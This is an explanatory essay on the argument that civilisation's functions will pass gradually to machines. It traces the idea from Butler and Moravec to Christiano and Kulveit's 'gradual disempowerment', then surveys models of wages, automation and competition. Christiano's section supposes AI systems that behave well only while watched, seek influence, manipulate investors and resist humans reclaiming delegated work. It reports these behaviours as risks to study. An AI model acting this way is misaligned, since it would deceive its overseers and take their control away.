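# Whether civilisation's important functions will be handed over to machines, and why

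## What the claim says and where it came from

Since the nineteenth century, some writers have argued that machines will take over the work that keeps a civilisation going, such as producing food, governing, doing research, and making and passing on culture. In most versions, people hand over this work gradually because machines do it better or more cheaply, and conquest plays little part. Eventually, people no longer control the civilisation, though it keeps running. The first of these writers said he was joking, a later one looked forward to the outcome, and most of the recent ones want to prevent it. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) now call the argument gradual disempowerment, meaning that humans lose influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, without any coordinated seizure of power.

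### What can pass to a machine

The argument is about functions, the jobs a society needs done if it is to continue, such as producing food, judging disputes, testing claims or passing on customs. For example, people and machines already share the job of supplying a city's water. Pumps move the water, while engineers set the pressure, chemists test samples, crews repair broken mains and a council sets the price. If the water still arrived with none of these people at work, the function would have moved to a machine platform, meaning the computers, AI models and robots that carry out a function once people no longer do.

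Delegation stops short of that point. It means letting a machine do a task or make a decision that a person used to handle, and it comes in degrees. Software may recommend a chlorine dose that the chemist then sets by hand. It may set the dose itself while the chemist reads the log each morning and can change the setting. This kind of check is called human review. Or the software may set the dose with nobody checking. A utility could stay at any of these stages for decades, so the fact that machines help with a job is little evidence that they will end up running it.

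"Machines run the water supply" can mean four things, which can pass to machines one at a time. Machines might do the work of digging, pumping and testing. They might make the decisions, such as which main to replace this year. They might set the goals those decisions serve, such as whether a low price matters more than a reserve against drought. Or they might own the proceeds, which are what customers pay minus costs, and so be able to spend them.

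A writer who predicts that machines will "take over" may mean only that they will do the work, which few people would regret, or that they will also make the decisions, set the goals and keep the proceeds. These changes can happen separately. Robots could do all the digging while engineers made every decision, or software could just as well make the decisions and send human crews from street to street. Software could come to set the goals without anyone voting for that, if councillors approved whatever targets it proposed because they couldn't judge the alternatives. The proceeds would presumably pass last, when an automated company kept its own revenue and spent it on growth, and no human owner could draw on it.

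### The argument in five premises

Laid out step by step, the claim needs five premises:

1. Machines come to outperform people at a function, in quality, speed or cost.
2. The people in charge of the function gain by handing it over.
3. Those who refuse lose ground to those who hand it over.
4. The transfers add up, so that people lose influence over the society as a whole as well as over single tasks.
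5. The transfers are hard to reverse.

None of the premises requires a machine that wants power, or even one that malfunctions. The first three describe a pressure on one function at a time. Without the fourth, they lead only to a society with less drudgery. Without the fifth, the first four lead only to mistakes that a later generation can correct. The extreme case of the fifth is lock-in, when undoing an earlier choice has become impractical or impossible.

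Performance, gain and competition are empirical matters. Anyone can compare a program's error rate and cost with a chemist's, see who adopts the program and watch what happens to those who don't. The answers will differ by function. A household cannot switch to the next town's cheaper water utility, so a council that keeps its engineers can cover the cost through higher bills and stay in business. A chip design firm or an army is not protected from competition in this way.

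The premise that transfers add up is partly factual, but it also depends on what counts as influence. If residents have no jobs at the waterworks but their votes still change the tariff, it isn't obvious that they have lost influence. Whether transfers can be reversed is also a factual question, but the situation it concerns hasn't arisen yet, so the evidence has to come from whether people managed to undo smaller transfers. Later sections test all five premises, starting with cost and competition, then turning to particular functions, and then to accumulation and reversal.

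### Succession: Butler and Moravec

Samuel Butler, an Englishman, published the idea on 13 June 1863 in a letter to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, treated machines as a new kingdom of life alongside plants and animals. Butler asked which creature would succeed man as the dominant one on earth, and answered that people were building it. In his analogy, usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals.

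This letter already contains much of the later argument. People keep improving machines because they gain from each improvement. Eventually, people are to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler expected machines to be kind masters because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. He also saw that this protection would end once machines could reproduce by themselves and no longer needed people, and he remarked that it was in people's own interest to give machines that ability. The letter does not include competition between human societies, so although people select machines, nobody falls behind for refusing them.

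Butler ended his letter by proposing, as a test of reversibility, that people destroy every machine at once. If a reader objected that this was impossible, he wrote, the objection itself "proves that the mischief is already done". But it would prove only that people need machines, and Butler confuses needing them with obeying them. Victorian Britain could not have given up wheat either, yet wheat did not govern it.

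In 1865 Butler rewrote and enlarged the letter for a paper called the *Reasoner*, as he recalled in a late preface to *Erewhon*, the 1872 satirical novel that grew out of it. The novel's chapter on machines adds an argument from speed, which is that machines' having little consciousness now does not guarantee they won't have more later, since they have advanced so far in a few hundred years while animals and plants have hardly advanced at all.

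Some critics took the chapter for mockery of Darwin's *Origin of Species*, and Butler wrote to Darwin on 11 May 1872 to correct them. He called the theory that machines would supplant the human race "obviously absurd" and said he had developed it "for mere fun", to show how a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd proposition plausible. His real target was Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), a work of theology that argued from the course of nature. Samuel Butler had a reason to play the idea down, since he revered Darwin's book, but there are no good grounds for doubting his account. The founding text of this tradition is therefore a parody of argument by analogy. Its conclusion could still be true, but a serious version has to show how the transfer would work in actual firms, governments and laboratories, and cannot rely on a likeness between machines and species.

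For several decades the theme appeared mostly in fiction. The historical survey *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* describes S. Fowler Wright's story "Automata" (1929), in which machines design their own offspring and no longer need people to service them. The story ends in human extinction. In other stories, people live in comfort on what machines produce. A companion chapter, *The Next Evolution*, describes one of these, Campbell's "The Machine", in which people regain their independence only because the Machine decides to leave the planet.

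In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Hans Moravec (1978), a roboticist then at Stanford, added competition to the argument. He asked why any sane person would hurry towards machines that could replace people in every situation. He replied that societies face evolutionary pressure just as organisms do, and that those that automate grow richer and survive hard times better. If the United States alone stopped developing technology, he argued, it would fall to Soviet arms or to the economic success of its trading partners, and the ideals behind its decision would then count for nothing. This argument relies on selection pressure, which tends to make practices more common if they help their users grow or survive, whether or not anyone prefers them. Moravec added that if all of humanity stopped together, some virus or asteroid would eventually wipe it out.

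He supported the first premise with a calculation. He took the brain to have 40 billion neurons, each able to change state 1,000 times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. That was about a million times the power of the PDP-10, a computer that many researchers then used. Computing costs had been falling tenfold every five years, so it seemed the gap could close within decades. A separate comparison with the pace of biological evolution suggested "truly smart machines by 2010". That date was wrong, and the processing estimate didn't cover the time needed to develop the right programs, which Moravec conceded was controversial. The competitive argument does not depend on the date or the processing estimate.

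Moravec called this process a genetic takeover in a paper for a 1987 workshop on artificial life at Los Alamos, published in 1989 as *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway*. The term came from A. G. Cairns-Smith, whose 1982 book on the origin of life proposed that mineral crystals were the first things to copy themselves, and that organic molecules began as their by-products and then displaced them. In Moravec's version, culture is displacing genes in the same way. He wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that culture still depends on human bodies, but that machines do more each year to maintain and extend it. He expected that soon "virtually no essential human function, physical or mental, will lack an artificial counterpart". In his account, the takeover will be complete when machines can also repair, reproduce and improve themselves, because culture can then pass from one generation of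 machines to the next without people.

Moravec welcomed this. He had argued in 1978 that people die anyway and live on only through their children and their culture, so they should rejoice to see the culture grow robust. Machine civilisation, he said, would "certainly take along everything we consider important". That assurance is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. If failing social systems wither, any part of human culture that does not help its carriers expand should wither too, and much of what people consider important may not help them expand. His outlook still has adherents. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a Silicon Valley dinner where the host, as one guest paraphrased him, told a table of AI workers that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically.

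Moravec's later essay *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) shows why it helps to consider work, decisions, goals and proceeds separately. It predicts that by about 2050 automated companies will do nearly all the work and make the business decisions. People will still set the goals, because only people vote and because they can have the whole body of corporate law built into the companies' software. They will also keep a large part of the proceeds, because taxes on the robot industries will pay for a pension whose starting age gradually falls towards birth. Moravec could therefore predict that machines would take over nearly all labour while people continued to rule, at least for a time.

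### Drifting into dependence

In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to a wide readership in *Wired* magazine. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) reproduced a passage that had troubled Joy when he read it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He learned only when he turned the page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning of this passage. People have discussed it apart from its author ever since.

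The passage supposes that machines can do everything better than people, then considers two cases. In one, people let the machines decide without oversight. Kaczynski argued that people would "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they had no practical choice left, without either choosing to hand over power or having the machines seize it. At first they would accept machine decisions because the results were better. Meanwhile, society would grow more complex, until people could no longer make the decisions that kept it running and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide".

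The passage adds a mechanism to Butler's test. A city that has automated its waterworks still depends on the pumps, but it may also have lost the people who know how to run them, in which case it depends on machines for judgement too. The passage doesn't rely on competition to explain the handover, since better results are enough reason to give each decision to machines. Its argument about complexity is weaker. It assumes that machine-run systems will keep growing more intricate, but designers might also use capable machines to make systems simpler to supervise.

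In Kaczynski's other case, a tiny elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else. This is power concentration, which differs from all people losing control, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. For example, requiring a human to approve every large decision gives some protection against people gradually losing control to machines, but it doesn't protect against the person who approves the decisions.

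Joy took his worries to his friend Danny Hillis, a fellow computer designer, and asked about Kurzweil's scenario of humans merging with robots. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Joy reports that Hillis seemed at peace with this. Hillis's answer could also summarise what the passage warns against.

Nineteen years later, in *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed another cause of the drift. He starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them find out what is true, and a fall in reported crimes is easier to measure than a fall in actual crime. Machine learning works by trying huge numbers of strategies and keeping those that score well, so it widens the gap between how well we can pursue the two kinds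 of goal. Society's direction then comes to depend on the goals it can measure.

The argument changes the first premise when applied to the waterworks. Suppose the city judges its software by the number of complaints and failed tests. The software could improve both figures by making the water cleaner, or by using a complaints form that people give up on and a sampling schedule that avoids the bad pipes. A machine can therefore score better than people on these measures, and be given the job, without doing it better. Christiano expected people to notice such failures and fix the measures for a while, until fixing them also became too hard for human reasoning. He thought some states might slow this process but would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Investors would still own shares, but advisers would manipulate them into believing that their money was having an effect.

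The second half of the essay is more speculative. Training might produce systems that seek influence, because a system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well while its overseers are watching. Such systems might break down together in a crisis, or leaders might find that their orders to the army have no effect. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce such systems. He presented both halves as accounts of what happens if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what their operators intend.

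In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he was blunter about whether people could go back. He argued that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion artificial employees, they have no other way to get it done, and the workforce is powerful enough to stop them from taking it back. Nearly everyone doing anything in the world, counting the machines, would oppose a rollback. The lack of an alternative is Kaczynski's point about dependence. Opposition from the machines is a separate obstacle, which exists only if they have aims of their own or someone has given them aims that a rollback would frustrate.

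### Disempowerment in six claims

The fullest statement of the argument dates from January 2025. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, dropped the assumption that AI systems disobey. An aligned AI is one that does what a stated person or group wants, and in their account every system could be aligned with the firm or agency that runs it while the society as a whole slipped away from its members. The water utility's software does what the manager asks, the bank's does what the bank asks, and nobody has asked for a city whose residents have no leverage. A position paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) with the same argument followed that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The argument has six claims:

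1. People act on large systems such as economies and states, and these at present give people a fair amount of what they want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep the systems in line: what people do on purpose, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. As the systems come to rely less on people, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
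4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in the others worse.
6. If many of them drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and at the extreme unable to keep themselves alive.

The paper's main contribution is the second claim's distinction between explicit control and implicit dependence. Explicit control means steering an institution on purpose, for example by voting, buying, striking or suing. Residents who dislike their water can vote the council out or take the utility to court. Implicit dependence is an institution's need for human workers, taxpayers, soldiers or audiences, which gives it a reason to serve them. The utility needs chemists, who drink the same water as everyone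 else and may refuse to hide a bad result. The council needs residents healthy enough to work and pay taxes, even between elections. Automation directly removes implicit dependence. It also weakens part of explicit control, because a strike threatens an employer only if the employer needs the strikers.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the distinction to the economy, culture and the state. They point out that consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of US output, and that labour's share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. So far, the economy has mostly consisted of people producing things for other people. They concede that implicit dependence is hard to appreciate "because we have never seen its absence". This is a real weakness in the evidence for the third claim, which has to rest on partial cases, such as states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes, because nobody has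 seen a society stop needing its people. A critic can fairly answer that laws and habits might sustain institutions that were first created out of necessity.

The sixth claim covers two outcomes, one much worse than the other. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but have less and less influence over what happens. For example, the water is clean and cheap and household incomes rise, but residents have no say in where the next reservoir goes. Kulveit and colleagues regard even this as an enormous loss, because humanity would no longer direct resources to ends of its own choosing, and they warn that prosperity could hide it. Someone who cares only about comfort will see little to regret. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs, such as when machine-run industries outbid households for the water itself, or the network that serves homes decays because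 serving them is no longer profitable.

The worse outcome depends on assumptions that the milder one doesn't need, and the paper supports these less well than it supports the drift. Machine-run demand has to grow large enough to price people out of land, energy and raw materials, and governments have to be unable or unwilling to step in. Moravec had described the same squeeze in his later book *Robot*, in a passage that Joy also quoted. He wrote that in a completely free market, robot industries would drive the price of matter, energy and space beyond human reach. He thought that taxes on those industries could still keep people in high style, "perhaps for a long while".

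## When a machine is cheaper than a person

Whether a machine gets a job depends on its cost as well as its skill. An employer may choose a program that writes worse reports than a person if they are good enough and cost a tenth as much, or reject one that writes better reports because each ties up an expensive computer. Employers who want to keep costs down compare the cost of one acceptable report from each. This is the hourly cost of employing the person or using the machine, divided by the number of acceptable reports produced in an hour.

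Failed attempts and human review add to the machine's cost. Suppose a program writes reports for 2 dollars per attempt, half its attempts are good enough, and an employee who costs 60 dollars an hour needs six minutes to check each one. An attempt and its check then cost 8 dollars, so an acceptable report costs 16 dollars on average. The employee would need an hour to write the report, which would cost 60 dollars, so the program is cheaper. If each check takes 40 minutes, an acceptable report costs 84 dollars and the employee is cheaper. This would be true even if the program were free, since the checks alone would cost 80 dollars. Machines therefore tend to take over work sooner when the results are quick to check. An employer who can tolerate some errors can also save most of the cost by skipping the checks.

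### Why software differs from earlier machinery

Power looms displaced hand weavers for the same reason, but a mill owner paid about as much for the hundredth loom as for the first. Software costs a great deal to develop and far less to copy. If a program costs 100 million dollars to develop, the development cost per report is 100 dollars if it writes a million reports and 10 cents if it writes a billion.

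Kulveit and colleagues argue from this difference that AI systems scale more easily than people. A human expert takes years to train and cannot be copied, whereas copying an AI system takes only computing resources. The system also works without tiring and can serve customers anywhere. Its developers can change it much faster than people can learn a new skill, and one update can improve every copy. A bad update also reaches every copy, so it can spoil a million reports in an afternoon, which a staff of separately trained people would be unlikely to do.

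Two further pressures have little to do with what the machines can do. Employers owe their human staff minimum wages, safe conditions and social security contributions, but AI systems bring few equivalent costs. People also have less reason to spend years learning a skill once they expect machines to take it over, so the human alternative gets worse before the machine is ready.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complex ones. Someone still had to decide what a calculator should calculate. AI systems can increasingly make that decision too, so Kulveit and colleagues doubt that workers will find new tasks as they did before.

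The scale argument has a limit, because every copy needs hardware. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo puts the peak capacity of all the world economy's computers at about 10^21 operations per second, and a human brain at between 10^16 and 10^18. On those figures, the world's computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The comparison is crude, since a program does not have to imitate a brain to do an accountant's job. Still, a billion copies of a program cannot all work at once while there are too few chips to run them.

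### What comparative advantage guarantees

Comparative advantage is a standard reply among economists to the worry that machines will become better at everything. Under this principle, which David Ricardo worked out for trade between countries, both sides can gain from trade even if one is better at producing every good, because the time the better producer spends on one good is time it cannot spend on another. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a version in which an AI as far above people as people are above ants might still find some exchange with people useful, because its own time has other uses.

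Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce either 100 reports or 20 designs, while a person can produce one report or one design. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to make one design it could write five reports, whereas a person could write only one. If 20 people switch from reports to designs for an hour, they make 20 more designs and 20 fewer reports. The machine can then spend an hour on reports instead of designs, which gives 100 more reports and 20 fewer designs. Together they produce as many designs as before and 80 more reports, so it makes sense for people to specialise in designs.

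Anyone who wants designs can rent a machine for an hour and get 20, so a design sells for no more than one twentieth of the price of a machine-hour. A person who makes one design an hour can therefore earn at most 2.5 cents an hour if a machine-hour costs 50 cents, or 20 dollars an hour if it costs 400 dollars.

In general, let p be the price of a machine-hour, h the number of units a person makes in an hour at some task, and m the number a machine makes. The wage for that task cannot exceed

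p × h / m.

People can choose the task that suits them best, so the ceiling on their wage is the highest value of p × h / m among the tasks they can do. This assumes that buyers accept the machine's output as equal to a person's. If no machine can do a task, m is zero and there is no such ceiling.

Skills determine h / m, but p depends on how scarce computing is. A machine-hour costs 400 dollars only if another customer would pay that much and nobody can build enough machines to bring the price down. This could happen while chips and power stations are slow to build, and people could then earn decent wages alongside far more capable machines. Once suppliers can add machines freely, competition pushes the price towards the cost of building and running one more. Comparative advantage still ensures that people have useful work, but that work may pay too little to live on.

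Cheaper machine time lowers the designer's top wage in dollars, but that wage still buys five reports an hour, because the price of a report, which takes one hundredth of a machine-hour, falls in proportion. The designer may no longer be able to afford things that machines don't make cheaper, such as land. On 2.5 cents an hour, a designer could buy plenty of reports but probably couldn't rent a room.

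### Wages while some tasks remain

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, modelled what happens to wages as machines take over one task after another. They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can perform every task people can. They assume that all work consists of very small tasks of differing complexity, and they prefer to measure complexity by how much computing a machine needs for the task. As technology advances, machines become able to do more complex tasks. In their model, a unit of capital (machines, computers and other equipment) does as much as a unit of labour at any task machines can do. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

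Korinek and Suh answer the usual objection that new kinds of job have always appeared as old ones vanished. They argue that new jobs recombine the same small tasks, so a machine that can do those tasks can do the new jobs as well. Writing instructions for AI models, for example, was a new job, but it consists of defining a goal, drafting a request, and reading and judging the result, all of which people did long before.

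Each newly automated task pushes wages in two directions. Output rises, because plentiful capital replaces scarce labour, and this makes the tasks left to people more valuable. But the same number of people now share fewer tasks, so their labour becomes less scarce. At first the gain in output matters more and wages rise, and later the crowding matters more and wages fall. Write F for the share of tasks that machines can do, K for the amount of capital and L for the amount of labour. A unit of labour earns more than a unit of capital as long as

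K / F > L / (1 − F),

which means that each automated task gets more capital than each remaining task gets labour. Once the two sides are equal, one more worker adds only what one more unit of capital would add, and earns the same.

In one example, there is ten times as much capital as labour and the tasks are strong complements. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks. They start to drop at around 83 per cent, and have fallen by about 85 per cent by the time machines can do 91 per cent. Wages can therefore collapse while 9 per cent of tasks still need a person. They end up at the level they would have had with no automation.

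That example holds capital fixed. In practice people save and invest, and a larger stock of machines makes workers scarce again, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. If there is an endless supply of ever harder tasks, workers can stay ahead. With the values that Korinek and Suh chose, wages keep growing as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18 per cent a year. If it shrinks faster, wages fall to what capital earns. And if the supply of tasks is finite, wages collapse once machines can do all of them, however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulated four cases:

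| Scenario | How machines take over tasks | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Grow at about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, leaving a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

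The 5 and 20 years come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023, so the model is not independent evidence for those dates. The results also depend on the model's other assumptions. If production needs land or minerals, whose supply is fixed, wages eventually fall even under business as usual. With a weight of 10 per cent on such resources, wages peak after about 10 years, and labour earns no more than capital after 25. But if machines also do research, faster technical progress raises the returns to everything, including wages. If workers differ in skill, those whose work machines cannot yet do earn more and more, but they are a shrinking group, and most others lose.

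The model depends most on how many hard tasks there are and how hard they get, and nobody has good data on either.

### Where wages settle

Restrepo looks at the long run, when AGI exists and computing has become abundant. He assumes that some finite amount of computing, perhaps huge, can replace a person at any kind of work. He includes even therapy, because he argues that a tireless program with perfect knowledge of the patient could make up for the missing human touch. Some customers may still insist on a person, as a later section discusses. He also assumes that the supply of computing grows without limit.

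He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. His examples include producing food and energy, doing science and keeping order. Other work, such as crafts, hospitality and the work of judges, is supplementary, because the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays the same. In the long run, machines do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, and people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

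If the economy needs more of both reports and designs, it will eventually pay to put some machines on designs, even if people have the comparative advantage there. The number of machines keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, so if machines only wrote reports, there would be ever more reports for the same number of designs. Once machines also make designs, their cost sets the price of a design, and the designer earns exactly p × h / m. Restrepo's result for the whole economy has the same form. People who compete with machines earn the value of the computing needed to replace them, measured at whichever of their tasks needs the most computing. People whose supplementary work isn't automated earn less than the value of the computing needed to replace them, because otherwise it would pay to automate their work too.

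Wages do not fall to zero in this model, because more computing always produces more output and so always has some value. But wages stop growing, while output keeps growing with the supply of computing. Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing, who may or may not include most people.

Restrepo also proves that total wages are at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, some workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce as they used to and earn more. But "before AGI" in the proof means an economy in which computers do no work. Today's wages probably already include large gains from computers, so they could fall well below their current level without contradicting the proof, much as wages fall back to their starting point in Korinek and Suh's example. The zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid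 machine-run firms for them. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails when such resources limit output, although he expects AGI to expand their supply.

The path wages take depends on whether computing or programs are in short supply. If programs can do the work but computing is scarce, machines take over tasks gradually and total wages rise in the meantime. If computing is plentiful but the programs don't exist yet, employers adopt each program as soon as it works. Wages can then drop suddenly, and they always do when a machine becomes able to perform the last task that only workers could.

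Restrepo's title refers to a loss that would remain even if wages held up. He writes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI they would not be missed, because the economy would have lost most of its dependence on workers.

### Bottlenecks

In both models, necessary tasks that machines cannot do can keep wages high if there are enough of these tasks to keep workers scarce. Economists who expect modest effects from AI often argue that such tasks will remain for a long time. Suppose software developers spend half their time writing code and half reviewing it. A program that writes code instantly can at most double their output, because every line still needs review. An hour of reviewing also becomes more valuable, since it now leads to more finished software.

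Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's data on who had adopted which AI tools, and compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, to agents that work on a task alone. Developers who adopted all of them wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, made 180 per cent more commits (saved batches of changes) and worked on 50 per cent more projects. But they put out only 30 per cent more releases, the packaged versions that other people can use.

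Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch had not. Either many of the extra apps are poor or users need longer to find the good ones, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the machine's output and the human work that follows it. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither could make up for a shortage of the other. At 0.25, if a product has two stages of equal weight and people spend no more time on the second, unlimited machine output at the first raises total output by only about 26 per cent.

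The data are good, but they leave out software that companies build for their own use, and they measure quality only indirectly. The study supports the bottleneck argument for the tools of 2022 to 2026, but it also gives some evidence that the bottleneck is easing. Autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for all the tools together, and the estimates suggest that the newer agents help at later stages as well as with writing code.

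A bottleneck protects the people working in it only until a machine can do their task. The more those people earn, the more an employer gains by replacing them with a machine, and in Restrepo's account of the long run, the bottlenecks are exactly the tasks that machines are certain to take on. Anyone who expects the protection to last needs a reason to think machines will remain poor at reviewing, choosing and judging, and whether they will depends more on the technology than on economics.

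### How long a task machines can finish

The most widely used measure of progress on this question comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long a human expert takes to do each task in a large set, then fits a curve for each AI model that relates its chance of success to that time. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. A four-hour horizon does not measure how long the model itself works or what it costs to run.

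In METR's January 2026 table, GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of 214 minutes. A correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The horizon has recently doubled about every four months.

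Some of that growth was easier to achieve than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes turned out to be almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller step than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty for AI rises fairly steadily with each doubling of human time, so this does not affect the more recent gains.

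A success rate of 50 per cent is also worth much less if checking is slow. Under the cost rule, a program that succeeds half the time at a day-long task saves money if its work can be tested in minutes, but may save nothing if an expert needs half a day to check it. METR has mostly used tasks that a computer can score, which are also the kind that AI developers find easiest to train for.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), came out on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design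 new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is the best current evidence that reviewing and choosing are harder to automate than writing code, but it covers only a few kinds of task and does not show how long the gap will last.

Evidence from day-to-day work inside AI companies supports the same conclusion. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that models handle much shorter tasks in this work than the benchmarks suggest. In OpenAI's research, the length of task that models could complete with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. This record covers only four months at one company, but the cost rule applies to real work, which benchmark tasks only approximate.

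### Employment so far

If machines were already cheaper than people across many jobs, payroll data should show job losses. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared how employment had changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6 per cent, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4 per cent.

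Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

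This fits the idea that AI can most easily replace knowledge that people have already written down, which is much of what a new graduate offers. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. However, it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, which supports AI as a cause. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the findings, adds that estimates which adjust for overall changes in each firm's hiring point the same way but depend more on the choice of method.

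Employers have mostly adjusted by hiring fewer young people, seldom by dismissing those they already employed, and base pay has changed little. In the models, wages fall until everyone who wants work has it, but employers rarely offer a graduate a fraction of the usual salary because software has become cheap. They may not advertise the post at all. If so, the first sign of a falling wage ceiling would be fewer job openings, while pay in the remaining jobs would look much the same.

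## How competition pushes organisations to delegate

Low cost gives an employer a reason to want to hand a job to a machine. If its rivals delegate, an organisation may also have to hand over jobs that its leaders would rather leave with people. Those leaders may distrust the machine, worry that nobody on the staff will be able to take the job back, or believe that a person ought to decide.

### When both sides would rather keep control

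Suppose two firms design chips. At both, engineers review every design before it goes to the factory, which takes weeks. Either firm could let software approve its designs and so sell its chips sooner. While the firms are evenly matched, each earns a profit of 5. If only one drops the review, it earns 9 and its rival earns 1. If both drop it, they are evenly matched again and earn 5 each, because the benefit of faster chips goes to their customers. Suppose too that the leaders of each firm would give up 2 of profit to keep their engineers in charge. Counting that preference, the outcomes are worth this much to them:

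| | B keeps the review | B drops the review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the review** | A gets 7, B gets 7 | A gets 3, B gets 9 |
| **A drops the review** | A gets 9, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

A does better by dropping the review whether B keeps it (9 against 7) or drops it (5 against 3). B's leaders reason in the same way, so both firms drop the review and end up with 5, although both would have preferred the 7 from keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

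Dropping the review raises profit by 4 whatever the rival does, and the leaders value the review at only 2, so they drop it. They would keep it and accept the lost sales if they valued it at more than 4, and would drop it without regret if they didn't value it at all. The water utility faces no dilemma because it has no rivals.

A government can also change the result by fining any firm that drops the review. If the fine is more than 2, both firms do better by keeping the review, and each gets 7 instead of 5. A company may therefore sincerely ask for a law against something it is doing, and go on doing it until the law passes.

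States can face the same choice with more at stake. An army that waits for an officer to approve each target may lose to one that lets software choose in seconds, and few governments would accept defeat to keep the officer's approval. Nobody can fine a great power the way a government can fine a chip firm.

### How fast delegation could spread

Some leaders might keep the review regardless of the consequences. Delegation could still spread, because firms that delegate may outgrow theirs. A simple model shows how fast this selection pressure works.

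Let D be the combined size of the firms that delegate and R the combined size of the rest. If R grows at a rate g and D at a rate g + s, the ratio of D to R grows at the rate s. After t years,

ln(D / R) = ln(D₀ / R₀) + s × t,

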